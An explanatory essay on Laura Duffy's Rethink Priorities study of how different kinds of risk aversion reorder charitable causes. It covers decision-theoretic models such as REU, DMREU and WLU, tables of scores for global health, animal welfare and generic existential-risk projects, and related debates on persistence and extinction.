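# Laura Duffy on how risk aversion affects the priority of existential-risk work, including AI safety

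## What Duffy asked and which projects she compared

Cause prioritization means comparing charitable causes, such as malaria prevention, farm animal welfare and preventing human extinction, to work out where a donation does the most good. People who do this usually rank causes by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability. In October 2023 Laura Duffy, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, published a study of how a donor's aversion to risk affects these rankings.

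Duffy begins *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* with a choice between two options. Option A has a 99% chance of saving 10 people, for an expected value of 9.9 lives. Option B has a 1% chance of saving 1,200 people and otherwise saves nobody, for an expected value of 12 lives. A risk-neutral donor, who maximizes expected value, picks B. Many people hesitate because choosing B almost always means that ten people die whom A would almost certainly have saved. Duffy then changes the gamble to a one-in-100-billion chance of saving 1.2 trillion lives. The expected value is still 12 lives, so a risk-neutral donor must value both gambles equally.

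Duffy separates three attitudes that can lead a donor not to maximise expected value. Difference-making risk aversion is a reluctance to take actions that might achieve nothing or do harm, and it favours A. Avoid-the-worst risk aversion gives extra weight to the worst ways the whole world could turn out, and it can favour B even at worse odds. If B would save only 900 people, its expected value drops to 9, below A's, but a donor might still choose it because 900 deaths is the outcome she most wants to prevent. Ambiguity aversion is extra caution when the probabilities themselves are uncertain. Duffy's example is an option C, with an estimated 3% chance of saving 1,200 people and an estimated 1% chance of killing 1,800, neither of them firm. C's expected value is 18 lives saved, more than A's or B's, but many people would refuse it. Knowing that a donor is "risk-averse" is therefore not enough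 to predict her choice, since difference-making and avoid-the-worst risk aversion can favour different options.

The study is the fourth post in the CURVE sequence ("Causes and Uncertainty: Rethinking Value in Expectation") by Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigations Team. In introducing the sequence, Bob Fischer and Hayley Clatterbuck set out two common beliefs that the team wanted to examine. One is that donors should maximize expected value. The other is that doing so means prioritizing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects, above everything else. Their worry about the first belief is that an outcome can be as improbable as you like and still count for just as much, provided its stakes are proportionally larger. Very large numbers of animals that may not be sentient, or of future people, can then dominate the calculation.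 Duffy's study belongs to the first part of the sequence, which covers alternatives to maximizing expected value. In the second part, the team keeps expected value as the standard and checks whether existential-risk work really ranks highest by it.

Duffy has a statistics degree from the University of Chicago and worked on US budget and tax policy at the Progressive Policy Institute. Rethink Priorities' page on her lists her as a Senior Researcher on the Worldview Investigations Team. She posted the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, where the *Risk aversion* topic page now lists it under the name Laura Muresianu.

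### The projects

For global health, Duffy modelled donations to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, and to an organization that lobbies in developing countries for road-safety laws, such as drink-driving or helmet laws. The lobbying has roughly a 24% chance of succeeding. For animals, she modelled corporate campaigns to get egg-laying hens out of cages, a programme to stun farmed shrimp before slaughter, and a hypothetical programme to reduce harmful ammonia in the water on shrimp farms.

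The existential-risk entries are more abstract, because they are profiles with assumed numbers and don't represent particular charities. The risky project has a higher expected value than the conservative one, but a low chance of having any effect. The conservative project is more likely to work and less likely to backfire by raising the risk it was meant to lower. Duffy did not model AI safety or any other single field, so her figures describe existential-risk projects in general. Anyone applying them to an AI project would first have to decide which profile, if either, it resembles.

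Each cause therefore contains at least one safer bet and one longer shot. Risk aversion does not simply favour global health over existential risk, because lobbying for a road-safety law is also a gamble, and ignoring a small chance of extinction is a risky choice for anyone who cares most about avoiding the worst outcomes.

### How to read the scores

Duffy compares the projects in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each of which is one year of healthy life lost. She counts the DALYs that each project averts per $1,000, converting animal suffering into human-equivalent DALYs, and reports the result as a power of ten. A score of 3 means 1,000 DALYs averted per $1,000, a score of 3.5 means about 3,162, and each additional 0.3 roughly doubles the number averted.

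For a project that does net harm, she takes the logarithm of the size of the harm and puts a minus sign in front. A score of −5 therefore means a loss of 100,000 units per $1,000. A fall from 5 to −5 means that a very large expected gain has turned into an equally large loss, not that the project has lost nearly all its value.

The scores for a risk-neutral donor are as follows. The DALY figures are approximate, and most are the scores converted back into DALYs.

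| Project | Score | DALYs averted per $1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Risky existential-risk project, long period | 5.0 | 100,000 |
| Conservative existential-risk project, long period | 4.6 | 40,000 |
| Shrimp, ammonia | 3.2 | 1,500 |
| Risky existential-risk project, short period | 3.2 | 1,600 |
| Hens, cage-free campaigns | 3.1 | 1,300 |
| Conservative existential-risk project, short period | 2.8 | 600 |
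| Shrimp, stunning | 1.6 | 38 |
| Malaria nets | 1.3 | 19 |
| Road-safety laws | 1.3 | 20 |

A year of healthy life costs about $53 through malaria nets, about 80 cents through cage-free campaigns, and about one cent through the risky existential-risk project if its effects last long enough. Models that include risk aversion use risk-weighted units that differ from model to model, so it makes sense to compare projects within one model but not to compare a project's raw scores across models.

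These are Duffy's revised scores from 6 November 2023. The page on Rethink Priorities' site still has the original table, which rounds every score down to a whole number. In that table, the short-period conservative project scores 2 and hens score 3, which looks like a tenfold difference. The revised scores are 2.8 and 3.1, a twofold difference. The revision also corrected an error in the shrimp-stunning model, raising its estimate from about 30 DALYs to 38.

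### The period of impact

"Long" and "short" in the table refer to the period of impact, which is how long Duffy assumes a project's effect lasts before something else cancels it. She ran both existential-risk profiles twice, once with a short period of 100 to 1,000 years and once with a long period of 10,000 to 100,000 years. Both ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

If we ignore risk aversion, how the projects compare with hen welfare depends mainly on the length of the period. With the long period, the risky project beats hen welfare by a factor of about 80, and the conservative project beats it by a factor of about 30. With the short period, the risky project is barely ahead of hen welfare, and the conservative one does about half as well as hen welfare. Moving from the short period to the long one adds 1.8 to either project's score, roughly a sixtyfold increase, while choosing the risky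 project over the conservative one adds only 0.4. A risk-neutral donor deciding whether existential-risk work is the best buy should probably spend most of her time examining how long the period is.

Arvo Muñoz Morán took up that question in another CURVE report, Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?*. He uses "persistence" to mean how long an action lowers extinction risk. In the full technical version, *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, he gives the examples of a law restricting AI computing power, which might last five years until the next government repeals it, and a shield against asteroids, which might work for thousands of years.

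His model adds up the value of every future year, weighted by the chance that humanity is still there to enjoy it:

$$E(w)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\prod_{j=1}^{t}(1-r_j)\right]v_t$$

Here $r_j$ is the extinction risk in year $j$, $v_t$ is the value of year $t$ if humanity reaches it, and $T$ is the last year counted. An action multiplies the risk by $(1-f)$ for as long as its effect lasts, where $f$ is the fraction of the risk removed. The action's worth is the difference between this sum with the action and without it.

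Muñoz Morán ran the model on 20 scenarios that combine different assumptions about how risk and value change over time. Even when persistence is fixed, value differs by about eight orders of magnitude between the best and worst scenarios. In the simplest scenario, where risk and yearly value stay constant, longer persistence multiplies the value of an action by up to 30, with diminishing returns. He finds astronomical value only in certain scenarios, each of which depends on many assumptions. He also suspects that persistence rarely exceeds 50 years, because political and technological change weakens most interventions and because someone else would often have done something similar a little later.

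Fifty years is below even Duffy's short range, but persistence is not quite the same as her period of impact, whose meaning depends on the model. In some models, it is the time for which a project changes the probability of catastrophe, so Muñoz Morán's 50 years applies directly and seems to weaken the case for the high scores. In others, the project either prevents a catastrophe or doesn't, and the period lasts until some later event cancels the gain. A brief reduction in risk can then have a very long benefit, because people who survive a dangerous decade go on to have descendants.

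In one of Muñoz Morán's examples, the universe lasts 10,000 years, with a one-in-five chance of extinction spread evenly over the next century and a yearly risk of 0.01% after that. Halving the risk for five years is worth 28.6 times the value of the world this year. Nearly all of that value comes after the first century; the first 100 years account for only about half a year's value. The value of reducing risk now therefore depends a good deal on how safe the world becomes later, which a donor can't learn from any project's track record.

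The same uncertainty can also favor risk reduction. A commenter on Muñoz Morán's post pointed out that a yearly risk of 0.01%, his default for the calm era, leaves a chance of around $10^{-43}$ of surviving another million years. That comes close to assuming that long-lived civilizations are impossible, and a lower yearly risk in that era would make risk reduction far more valuable. Muñoz Morán warns against relying on the specific numbers because there is so little data to fit them to.

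The issue also arises in the organization's later work. In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched a Cross-Cause Fund, which uses an explicit model to divide donations among global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks (Rethink Priorities, 2026). Answering questions about the fund on the forum, Duffy said that five of the model's 14 worldviews, which together hold 30% of the total credence, give no weight to effects more than 100 years away. She advised donors who doubt far-future effects to set the later weights to zero.

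### What the animal scores rest on

The hen and shrimp scores depend heavily on the probability that the animal is sentient, which Duffy takes to mean having any capacity for welfare, and on its welfare range. Duffy explains the welfare range as the difference between the best and worst states the animal can experience, relative to a human's.

For hens, Duffy assumes a probability of sentience of about 90% and, if they are sentient, a welfare range between 0.02 and 1 with a mean of 0.29. For shrimp, the probability averages 40%, and the welfare range runs from 0.01 to 2 with a mean of about 0.44. Both distributions have a median of roughly 0.14, but the mean is higher for shrimp because their welfare range is more uncertain and has a long upper tail. Multiplying by the probability of sentience gives expected weights of about 0.26 for a hen and 0.18 for a shrimp. A risk-neutral donor thus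 gives shrimp more weight because of the uncertainty about them, which an ambiguity-averse donor would object to.

Even if the welfare range of a sentient hen is as low as 0.01 to 0.04, Duffy still expects cage-free campaigns to beat malaria nets, though by less than a factor of ten. Her ammonia result is less certain, because she did not know what such a programme would cost or how likely it was to succeed and used the figures for the stunning programme instead. The ammonia programme scores much higher than stunning because shrimp live with bad water for far longer than harvest and slaughter last.

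The unit is also a problem. A commenter on the forum objected that the weights behind DALYs have measured health, not welfare, since 2010. Pain relief can matter enormously to a patient dying of cancer but barely change the DALY count. If DALYs miss that much in humans, it is doubtful that they can capture a hen's relief at leaving a cage. The objection matters little for a study of how risk attitudes reorder projects, but it would matter a lot to anyone using the table to allocate money.

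Duffy is open about most of these limitations. Many of her parameters are guesses or considered judgments, and she presents the results as roughly how the projects compare if you accept her inputs and method. Her model of existential risk is deliberately simple, and she counts only the direct effects of each project. She also compares small donations made at a single moment and assumes no diminishing returns, so the best use of the next $1,000 may not be the best use of the next $100 million.

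## Caring about how the world turns out

A hen freed from a cage gains just as much whichever donor paid for the campaign. A donor who takes this seriously will compare the whole worlds that might result from her choice, including the parts she didn't affect, and will give no special importance to her own contribution. The case for this is impartiality. If two actions give the same people and animals the same chances of the same lives, none of those people or animals has a reason to prefer one action to the other.

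This outlook doesn't change how a risk-neutral donor ranks projects. The expected value of the whole world is the expected value of everything she can't affect plus the expected value of the change she makes, and the part she can't affect is the same whichever project she picks. The outlook matters for a donor who gives bad outcomes extra weight, because her project can fail without the world turning out badly. For example, she might pay for work to prevent extinction that achieves nothing, and humanity might survive anyway.

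Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, retells an example from the philosopher Lara Buchak that offers a reason to give the worst states extra weight. An acquaintance has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle, and you must treat it without knowing which. Heat cures a spasm but makes a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice leaves moderate pain from a spasm or mild pain from a pulled muscle. Buchak thinks you should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely, even if heat has somewhat better results on average. A donor to global causes also chooses for other people and can't consult most of them.

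### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak's theory for people who reason this way is risk-weighted expected utility (REU), which Duffy uses to model avoid-the-worst risk aversion. Buchak (2023) explains it in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* using the example of a trip to the beach. The trip has a utility of 2 in cold weather (probability 0.2), 3 in warm weather (0.4) and 6 in hot weather (0.4), so its expected utility is 4.

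You can get the same number by starting from the worst outcome and climbing. You are certain of at least 2, you have a 0.8 chance of at least 1 more, and you have a 0.4 chance of another 3 on top of that. The sum is 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 4. REU keeps these steps but passes each probability through a risk function, *r*:

$$REU = u(x_1)+\sum_{k=2}^{n} r(P_k)\,\bigl[u(x_k)-u(x_{k-1})\bigr]$$

Here $x_1$ is the worst outcome, $x_n$ is the best, $u$ is utility, and $P_k$ is the probability of doing at least as well as $x_k$. The function *r* never decreases, with $r(0)=0$ and $r(1)=1$. If $r(p)=p$, REU is expected utility. A risk-averse person has a convex *r*, such as $r(p)=p^2$, which shrinks small probabilities proportionally more than large ones. With this *r*, the trip to the beach is worth 2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12.

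Squaring amounts to caring three times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half. Mogensen reports that Buchak considers caring five times as much reasonable but close to the limit. Duffy set her own levels of risk aversion from intuition and a Twitter poll. About a third of the risk-averse respondents would gamble on saving 1,000 people, rather than save 10 for certain, only if the gamble had more than a 5% chance of working. Duffy treated 5% as a sensible cut-off for moderate risk aversion. Someone exactly at the cut-off has $r(0.05)=0.01$. If that person's *r* is a power of *p*, the power is about 1.54, so they are less risk-averse than someone who squares.

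### When the attitude favors preventing catastrophe

Someone who most wants to avoid the worst outcomes may or may not put existential risk first, depending on how likely the catastrophe is. Suppose the world has only two possible outcomes, a catastrophe with probability *q* and utility 0, and survival with utility *V*. Its REU is $r(1-q)V$, where $r$ is the risk function. If a project lowers *q* by a small amount *δ*, a risk-neutral donor values it at *δV*, and a donor who uses REU values it at $r'(1-q)\,\delta V$, where $r'$ is the slope of $r$.

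With $r(p)=p^2$, the slope is $2(1-q)$, where $q$ is the chance of catastrophe. If that chance is 10%, the project is worth 1.8 times its risk-neutral value. At 50% it is worth its risk-neutral value, and at 90% it is worth a fifth of it. When catastrophe is likely, survival is a lucky outcome, and a risk-averse donor gives lucky outcomes less weight. This kind of risk aversion therefore raises the value of existential-risk work only for donors who think the chance of catastrophe is below 50%.

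Even then the boost is modest. With squaring, it is at most a factor of two, or 0.3 on Duffy's scale, whereas moving from the short to the long period of impact adds 1.8.

### Duffy's eight states

Duffy's model has eight states of the world, compared with two in this example. The eight are the possible combinations of whether hens are sentient and suffering immensely, whether shrimp are, and whether the value of the future is lost in an existential catastrophe. An existential-risk project changes the probabilities of some of these states, while a cage-free campaign makes the states with suffering hens less bad.

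The table gives the scores from Duffy's study under moderate risk aversion, before she adds any ambiguity aversion. The other two columns show each project's value as a multiple of that of cage-free campaigns in the same model. The multiples are approximate because they come from the rounded scores.

| Project | REU score | Multiple of hens, risk-neutral | Multiple of hens, REU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
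| Risky existential-risk project, long period | 4.3 | 80 | 16 |
| Conservative existential-risk project, long period | 3.9 | 30 | 6 |
| Hens, cage-free campaigns | 3.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shrimp, ammonia | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Risky existential-risk project, short period | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.16 |
| Conservative existential-risk project, short period | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Shrimp, stunning | 1.4 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
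| Malaria nets | 1.3 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

With a long period of impact, existential-risk work still ranks first, but its lead over hen welfare is about a fifth of what it was. With a short period, the risky project goes from slightly ahead of hens to far behind them. Duffy says avoid-the-worst risk aversion gives extra value to cage-free campaigns because so much hen suffering probably exists already. An earlier model in Rethink Priorities' *The risks and rewards of prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience* also ranked chickens above humans and shrimp for a donor who gives extra weight to the worst cases, though it compared species and left out extinction.

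The formula alone doesn't seem to produce this pattern. If we treat each harm separately and square the probabilities, relieving hens that have a 90% probability of suffering gets a weight of $1-r(0.1)=0.99$, which is 10% more than the 0.9 a risk-neutral donor gives it. For shrimp, at 40%, the weight rises from 0.4 to 0.64, a gain of 60%. Preventing a catastrophe with a 10% probability gains 80%. Hens gain the least, yet in Duffy's table they hold their place while shrimp and existential risk fall, for reasons that remain unclear.

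The projects' own odds of success probably don't explain the loss. The risky and conservative projects lose the same amount, 0.7 with the long period and 0.9 with the short one, so the risky project keeps its lead of 0.4. That fits the two-outcome case, where only a project's average reduction in the probability of catastrophe matters. A 1% chance of cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth the same as a certain cut of a hundredth of a percentage point. A donor who cares only about how the world turns out, and who is confident in her estimates of these averages, has no reason to prefer the conservative project just because it is more likely to work.

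### Diminishing returns and independence

Economists usually explain risk aversion by diminishing returns. A second million dollars improves your life less than the first, so you turn down fair bets on money without any special rule for weighing probabilities. If this explained all risk aversion, REU would be redundant. But it fits altruism poorly, because the thousandth person you save has as much to lose as the first.

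Buchak also points to choices that no account of diminishing returns can fit. The best known are the Allais preferences, named after the economist Maurice Allais. Imagine a lottery with 100 tickets and these payouts:

| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | $1M | $5M | $0 |
| B | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| C | $0 | $5M | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1M | $1M |

People typically prefer B to A and C to D. For someone who maximizes expected utility, preferring B to A means that

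$$0.11\,u(1\text{M}) > 0.10\,u(5\text{M}) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

and preferring C to D means exactly the reverse, so no utility function allows both. REU does. If $5 million is worth twice as much to you as $1 million and you square probabilities, B scores 1 against 0.99 for A, and C scores 0.020 against 0.012 for D.

Defenders of expected utility can reply that gamble A has a further downside, the regret of holding ticket 100 after passing up a sure million. That may be true of people playing for money. For the reply to apply to a donor, she would have to give her own regret real weight against other people's lives, which is hard to reconcile with impartial concern for how the world turns out.

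The Allais preferences also reveal the most serious objection to REU. On tickets 90 to 100, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. The pairs differ only on tickets 1 to 89, where both gambles in each pair pay the same amount. Someone with these preferences therefore chooses between gambles based on a prize she would get on those tickets whichever gamble she picked. This violates the independence axiom, which requires that if you prefer one option to another, you still prefer it after mixing both with the same chance of some third outcome.

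Marcus A. Davis and Peter Wildeford of Rethink Priorities explain, in a post on how the organization handles uncertainty, that independence can be split into two weaker principles. Betweenness, which REU drops, requires a mixture of two options to rank somewhere between them. Homotheticity requires two options to keep their order when each is mixed with the same chance of the worst outcome. Weighted linear utility (WLU), which weights outcomes by how bad they are rather than by rank, drops this second principle.

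A defender of REU can say that tickets 1 to 89 matter because they determine whether winning nothing is rare bad luck or the normal result. She can also reply that expected utility has a similar problem if utility has no upper limit. Suppose you toss a coin until it lands heads and save 2 lives if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. The expected number of lives saved is infinite, but the number you actually save is always finite, so you would give it up for a fresh game, knowing that you would want to trade the next result too.

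This reply shows that expected utility also has a problem, but it is less pressing than REU's. The coin game requires infinitely many possible prizes, whereas REU conflicts with independence in a lottery with only 100 tickets. Capping utility removes the difficulty with the coin game, but it means treating further lives as almost worthless once enough people are safe.

### Futures worse than extinction

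Duffy's model always counts losing the future as bad, because none of its eight states contains a long future so miserable that extinction would have been better. She lists future suffering as a possible extension. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew includes such a future in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* and finds that risk aversion can then count in favor of extinction.

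Suppose, for example, a long happy future and an equally extreme long miserable one each have a probability of 1%, and humanity otherwise dies out early, with a utility of 0. A donor who squares probabilities gives the happy future a weight of $0.01^2$, or 0.0001, and the miserable one a weight of $1-0.99^2$, or 0.0199, which is about 200 times as much. If preventing extinction makes both long futures more likely, she will want to prevent extinction only if the happy future gains far more probability than the miserable one.

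Pettigrew applies the argument to risk-neutral donors too. He builds on Buchak's principle that when you choose for people whose attitude to risk you don't know, you should adopt the most risk-averse attitude within reason. We know nothing about future people's attitudes, so a donor who affects them should be very cautious, whatever her own attitude to risk. Pettigrew expects many readers to take this conclusion as a reason to reject the ethical assumptions behind it, and he is undecided himself.

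Mogensen argues that respect for other people's attitudes to risk can't justify applying risk aversion to total welfare. In his example, two people each have a welfare of 5, and you can toss a coin that will give one of them 11 and the other 0. Total welfare rises from 10 to 11 however the coin lands, so anyone who judges actions by total welfare must toss it. But if both people square probabilities, each values the toss at 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 and would rather keep the 5. Respecting their attitudes therefore means refusing a gamble that is certain to raise the total. Adding up each person's own valuation also doesn't work when the choice affects who will exist, as any choice about extinction does.

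Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) raise the same difficulty in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* with a choice about when to have a child. A child born now would have an equal chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. A different child, born later, would have a safe, merely satisfying life and would grow up bold. The cautious child's attitude to risk favors the safe life, and the bold child's favors the gamble, so whichever child you have, you should have chosen the other.

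These objections don't help a donor who is herself risk-averse. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's separate reply to her is the most convincing because it works whatever her attitude to risk. If she fears a miserable future, she can work on its possible causes, such as permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming. For any given reduction in the chance of misery, it is better to make happy or middling futures more likely than to make extinction more likely. Hastening extinction would also probably require war, engineered disease or runaway climate change, any of which could make a miserable future more likely.

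Their answer removes the case for hastening extinction without restoring the case for preventing it. Someone who gives misery this much weight should favor work that improves the long future over work that only makes that future more likely. This includes some existential-risk work in the broad sense, such as preventing permanent totalitarianism, which would be a lasting collapse in humanity's prospects.

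### The rest of the world

Duffy's states cover only the harms her projects address: malaria, hen and shrimp suffering, and existential catastrophe. The philosopher Christian Tarsney argues in *Exceeding Expectations* (2020) that uncertainty about everything else can lead even a cautious donor back toward maximizing expected value. His argument uses stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. Both REU and expected value maximization require a donor to prefer the dominating option.

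Duffy's opening choice is between a 99% chance of saving 10 people and a 1% chance of saving 1,200. Neither option dominates when you consider them alone. But suppose other people's efforts will save between zero and a million lives, with every number equally likely and independent of your choice. For any target between 1,200 and a million, the safe option raises the chance of reaching it by 9.9 in a million, and the gamble raises it by 12 in a million. The gamble does better at all those targets because its expected value is higher. The safe option still does better at the lowest targets, and the gamble would fully dominate only if background outcomes were more widely spread, with extreme results that are not too improbable.

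Tarsney thinks we are probably uncertain enough that even donors who dislike long shots must prioritize existential risk when it has the highest expected value. He calls such cases borderline because other reasonable estimates lead to the opposite answer.

Commenting on Duffy's post, Michael St Jules doubted that enough of the background is independent. For example, how moral value depends on brain size affects both the value of what a donor changes and the value of nearly everything she doesn't. Someone who thinks the world contains more suffering than happiness should also be more pessimistic about the value of prolonging it. His objection seems right about the calculation above, which depends on independence. He suggested simulating the choice with the background included, which would also test Duffy's REU results.

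### Using several theories

Expected value maximization can favor spending everything on tiny chances of enormous payoffs, but Davis and Wildeford don't think the alternatives clearly do better. REU can favor such gambles too, because a large enough payoff can make up for the reduced weight it gives small probabilities. Ignoring very small probabilities does rule out these gambles, but then a chance of one in 100 billion might count for nothing while a slightly larger one dominates the decision.

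They thought that the other theories should still affect what you do unless you are unreasonably confident in one, perhaps over 90%. Rethink Priorities therefore planned to keep calculating expected value but to use REU and WLU alongside it, looking for options that do well under all three. Their example was cage-free campaigns, which were never the worst option and rarely harmful under any of the theories. Where no option does well under all the theories, they suggested dividing resources among the reasonable approaches. Rethink Priorities has since included risk attitudes among the uncertainties it models for its Cross-Cause Fund.

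## Wanting one's own money to make a difference

Many donors would mind if their own gift achieved nothing, even if the world turned out well, so they care about more than how the world turns out. In *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience*, Clatterbuck imagines a philanthropist, Jane, who moves millions of dollars from feeding malnourished children to improving conditions on insect farms. Jane thinks the insects have only a 1% chance of being sentient, but there are so many of them that the expected value favors the farms. A critic could accept all of Jane's figures and still object that she has almost certainly wasted the money, when she could have been sure of helping someone.

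The same attitude could explain two common habits among donors, which *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) illustrates with Mustafa and Evie. Mustafa is choosing between malaria nets and deworming and thinks each has a 50% chance of doing no good. Splitting his gift lowers the chance that he achieves nothing to perhaps 25%, but also slightly lowers the gift's expected value. Evie believes that preventing extinction has the highest expected value, but she prefers global health because her $1,000 has perhaps a one in a trillion trillion chance of deciding whether humanity survives. Caution about the state of the world doesn't explain either choice.

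### What counts as a difference

For malaria nets or cage-free campaigns, the difference a donor makes is the number of DALYs her money averts. Under two of Duffy's models, DMREU and WLU, an existential-risk project makes a difference only if it averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Even a sensible project makes no difference if humanity would have survived without it.

A commenter on Duffy's post objected that nobody could observe such a difference, because a surviving world looks the same whoever saved it. But the models don't depend on observing it. They use probabilities, assigned in advance, that a project will avert a catastrophe, cause one or do neither. Shared credit is a bigger problem. Duffy grants that a project could be one of several that together avert a catastrophe, necessary but not sufficient on its own, and says this is hard to model. A donor who is one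 of many in her field is often in this position.

### DMREU: ranking the differences

Duffy and Clatterbuck built DMREU by applying Buchak's step-by-step formula to differences. For each way the world might be, take the value that results from the project and subtract the value that would have resulted from doing nothing. Then rank these differences from the worst, $d_1$, to the best, $d_n$:

$$DMREU=d_1+\sum_{k=2}^{n} r(P_k)\,\bigl[d_k-d_{k-1}\bigr]$$

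Here $P_k$ is the probability of making a difference of at least $d_k$, and $r$ is the risk function. Doing nothing always scores zero, so a donor who follows DMREU would rather do nothing than fund a project with a negative score.

Duffy labels each level of risk aversion with a threshold. Her "moderate" level, 0.05, is the cut-off from her Twitter poll. A donor at that level needs a 5% chance of saving 1,000 people before giving up saving 10 for certain, while a risk-neutral donor needs only 1%.

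If the risk function is again a power of *p*, a moderate donor has $r(p)=p^{1.54}$. Duffy's opening gamble, a 1% chance of saving 1,200 people, is worth about 1.0 lives to this donor, and the 99% chance of saving 10 is worth about 9.8.

Now suppose a project has a 1 in 100,000 chance of gaining a billion units of value and a 2 in a million chance of losing a billion. Its expected value is 10,000 − 2,000 = 8,000. Its DMREU is

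$$-10^9+r(0.999998)\times10^9+r(0.00001)\times10^9\approx-3{,}050$$

The possible loss contributes about −3,070, one and a half times its expected size, while the possible gain contributes about 20, roughly a five-hundredth of its expected size. Raising the tiny probability of a gain to a power above 1 nearly wipes it out, but the chance of avoiding harm is close to 1, so the same function gives the harm somewhat more weight. Without the chance of backfire, the score would be close to zero but still positive, so a dislike of futility alone can't make it negative.

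A less risk-averse donor with a 3% threshold would also reject this project, which would still score about −2,350. It becomes worth funding only if the threshold is below about 1.7%, which is close to risk neutrality.

### WLU: weighting by size

DMREU gives an outcome extra weight if it ranks near the bottom, however good or bad it is. In *Rational risk-aversion*, Bottomley and Williamson (2024) object that rank-based theories can make you dislike a random choice between two options you value equally. Suppose you square the probability of getting at least a given amount. A certain gain of 1 is worth 1 to you, and so is a 50% chance of 4. But if a coin toss decides which you get, you have a 75% chance of at least 1 and a 25% chance of 4, which is worth 0.5625 × 1 + 0.0625 × 3 = 0.75.

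WLU avoids this by attaching weights to the outcomes themselves. Applied to differences, it is

$$WLU=\frac{\sum_i p_i\,w(d_i)\,d_i}{\sum_i p_i\,w(d_i)}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the difference $d_i$, and $w$ is a positive weight that is larger for worse outcomes. A constant $w$ gives expected value. Duffy turns WLU into a theory about making a difference by setting the background value of the world to zero. Her "moderate" level for WLU is 0.10, which is a coefficient in the model and can't be compared with the 0.05 for DMREU.

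For example, the weights could be $w(d)=1/(1+d^{0.1})$ for gains and $w(d)=2-1/(1+|d|^{0.1})$ for losses. An outcome of zero has a weight of 1, a gain of a billion has a weight of 0.11, and a loss of a billion has a weight of 1.89. With these weights, the project that might backfire scores about −2,660, close to its DMREU.

Changing the size of the stakes can change whether a project is worth funding under WLU, but not under DMREU. If every gain and loss becomes a thousand times smaller, so does DMREU, and its sign stays the same. Under WLU with these weights, the same project is worth funding if it might gain or lose less than about 1,000 units, and worse than nothing above that. WLU therefore suits a donor who will take small chances of doing harm but becomes much more cautious when the harm could be enormous.

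### Duffy's results

The table gives Duffy's scores on the same logarithmic scale as before. The existential-risk rows are her general profiles, not estimates for AI safety or any other field.

| Project | Risk-neutral | DMREU, moderate | WLU, moderate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Risky existential-risk project, long period | 5.0 | −5.3 | −5.4 |
| Conservative existential-risk project, long period | 4.6 | −3.8 | −3.8 |
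| Shrimp, ammonia | 3.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Risky existential-risk project, short period | 3.2 | −3.3 | −3.3 |
| Hens, cage-free campaigns | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Conservative existential-risk project, short period | 2.8 | −1.8 | −1.6 |
| Shrimp, stunning | 1.6 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Malaria nets | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Road-safety laws | 1.3 | 0.87 | 0.58 |

Every existential-risk project is worse than doing nothing under both theories. In her summary for Rethink Priorities, Duffy says a 3% threshold is enough to rule out all of them under DMREU. The conservative projects remain worthwhile only at a low level of this aversion. A longer period of impact raises these projects' expected value, but here it makes them look worse because it also increases the harm if they backfire.

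The risky project's score of −5.3 means a loss of about 200,000 units per $1,000. If Duffy's risk function is close to the power function above, it counts harms at no more than about 1.54 times their expected size, so the project's expected harm must be at least 130,000 units. Its expected value is about 100,000, so its expected gain would be at least 230,000. The score doesn't suit a project that a donor thinks is much less likely to backfire than these figures imply.

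Cage-free campaigns lose about half their value under DMREU but are still about 40 times as valuable as malaria nets. Under WLU, they are harmful only at the highest level of risk aversion Duffy tested, where a small chance of great harm outweighs the good they do in most simulations. The ammonia programme loses more than 90% of its value under DMREU because shrimp may well not be sentient.

Without risk aversion, road-safety lobbying is worth as much as malaria nets, but it loses more than 60% of its value under DMREU and about 80% under WLU. Most of the loss under DMREU occurs because the power function reduces the weight on the lobbying's 24% chance of success to about 11%. A donor who has settled on global health therefore still has to decide how much she minds the chance of achieving nothing.

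### The coin and the collective

Greaves and colleagues argue that an aversion like this can't come from pure benevolence, which they define as preferring whatever makes the world better. They consider two options whose results depend on a coin toss. The figures are the total value of the world, where *x* is a small positive number.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---:|---:|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
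| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + *x* |

A gives an even chance of 10 or 20, and B gives the same except that its better result is slightly higher, at 20 + *x*. B therefore stochastically dominates A, and anyone who cares only about how the world turns out should choose it. But A makes a difference of 10 however the coin lands, while B makes a difference of either 0 or 20 + *x*. Someone who cares about the difference they make, and has the exponent of 1.54, would choose A unless *x* were more than about 9.

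B looks futile only because it does nothing if the coin lands heads, and in that case the world is already doing well. Work to prevent extinction likewise achieves nothing in futures that were safe anyway. A donor who counts this against the work is penalizing it because it might turn out to be unnecessary.

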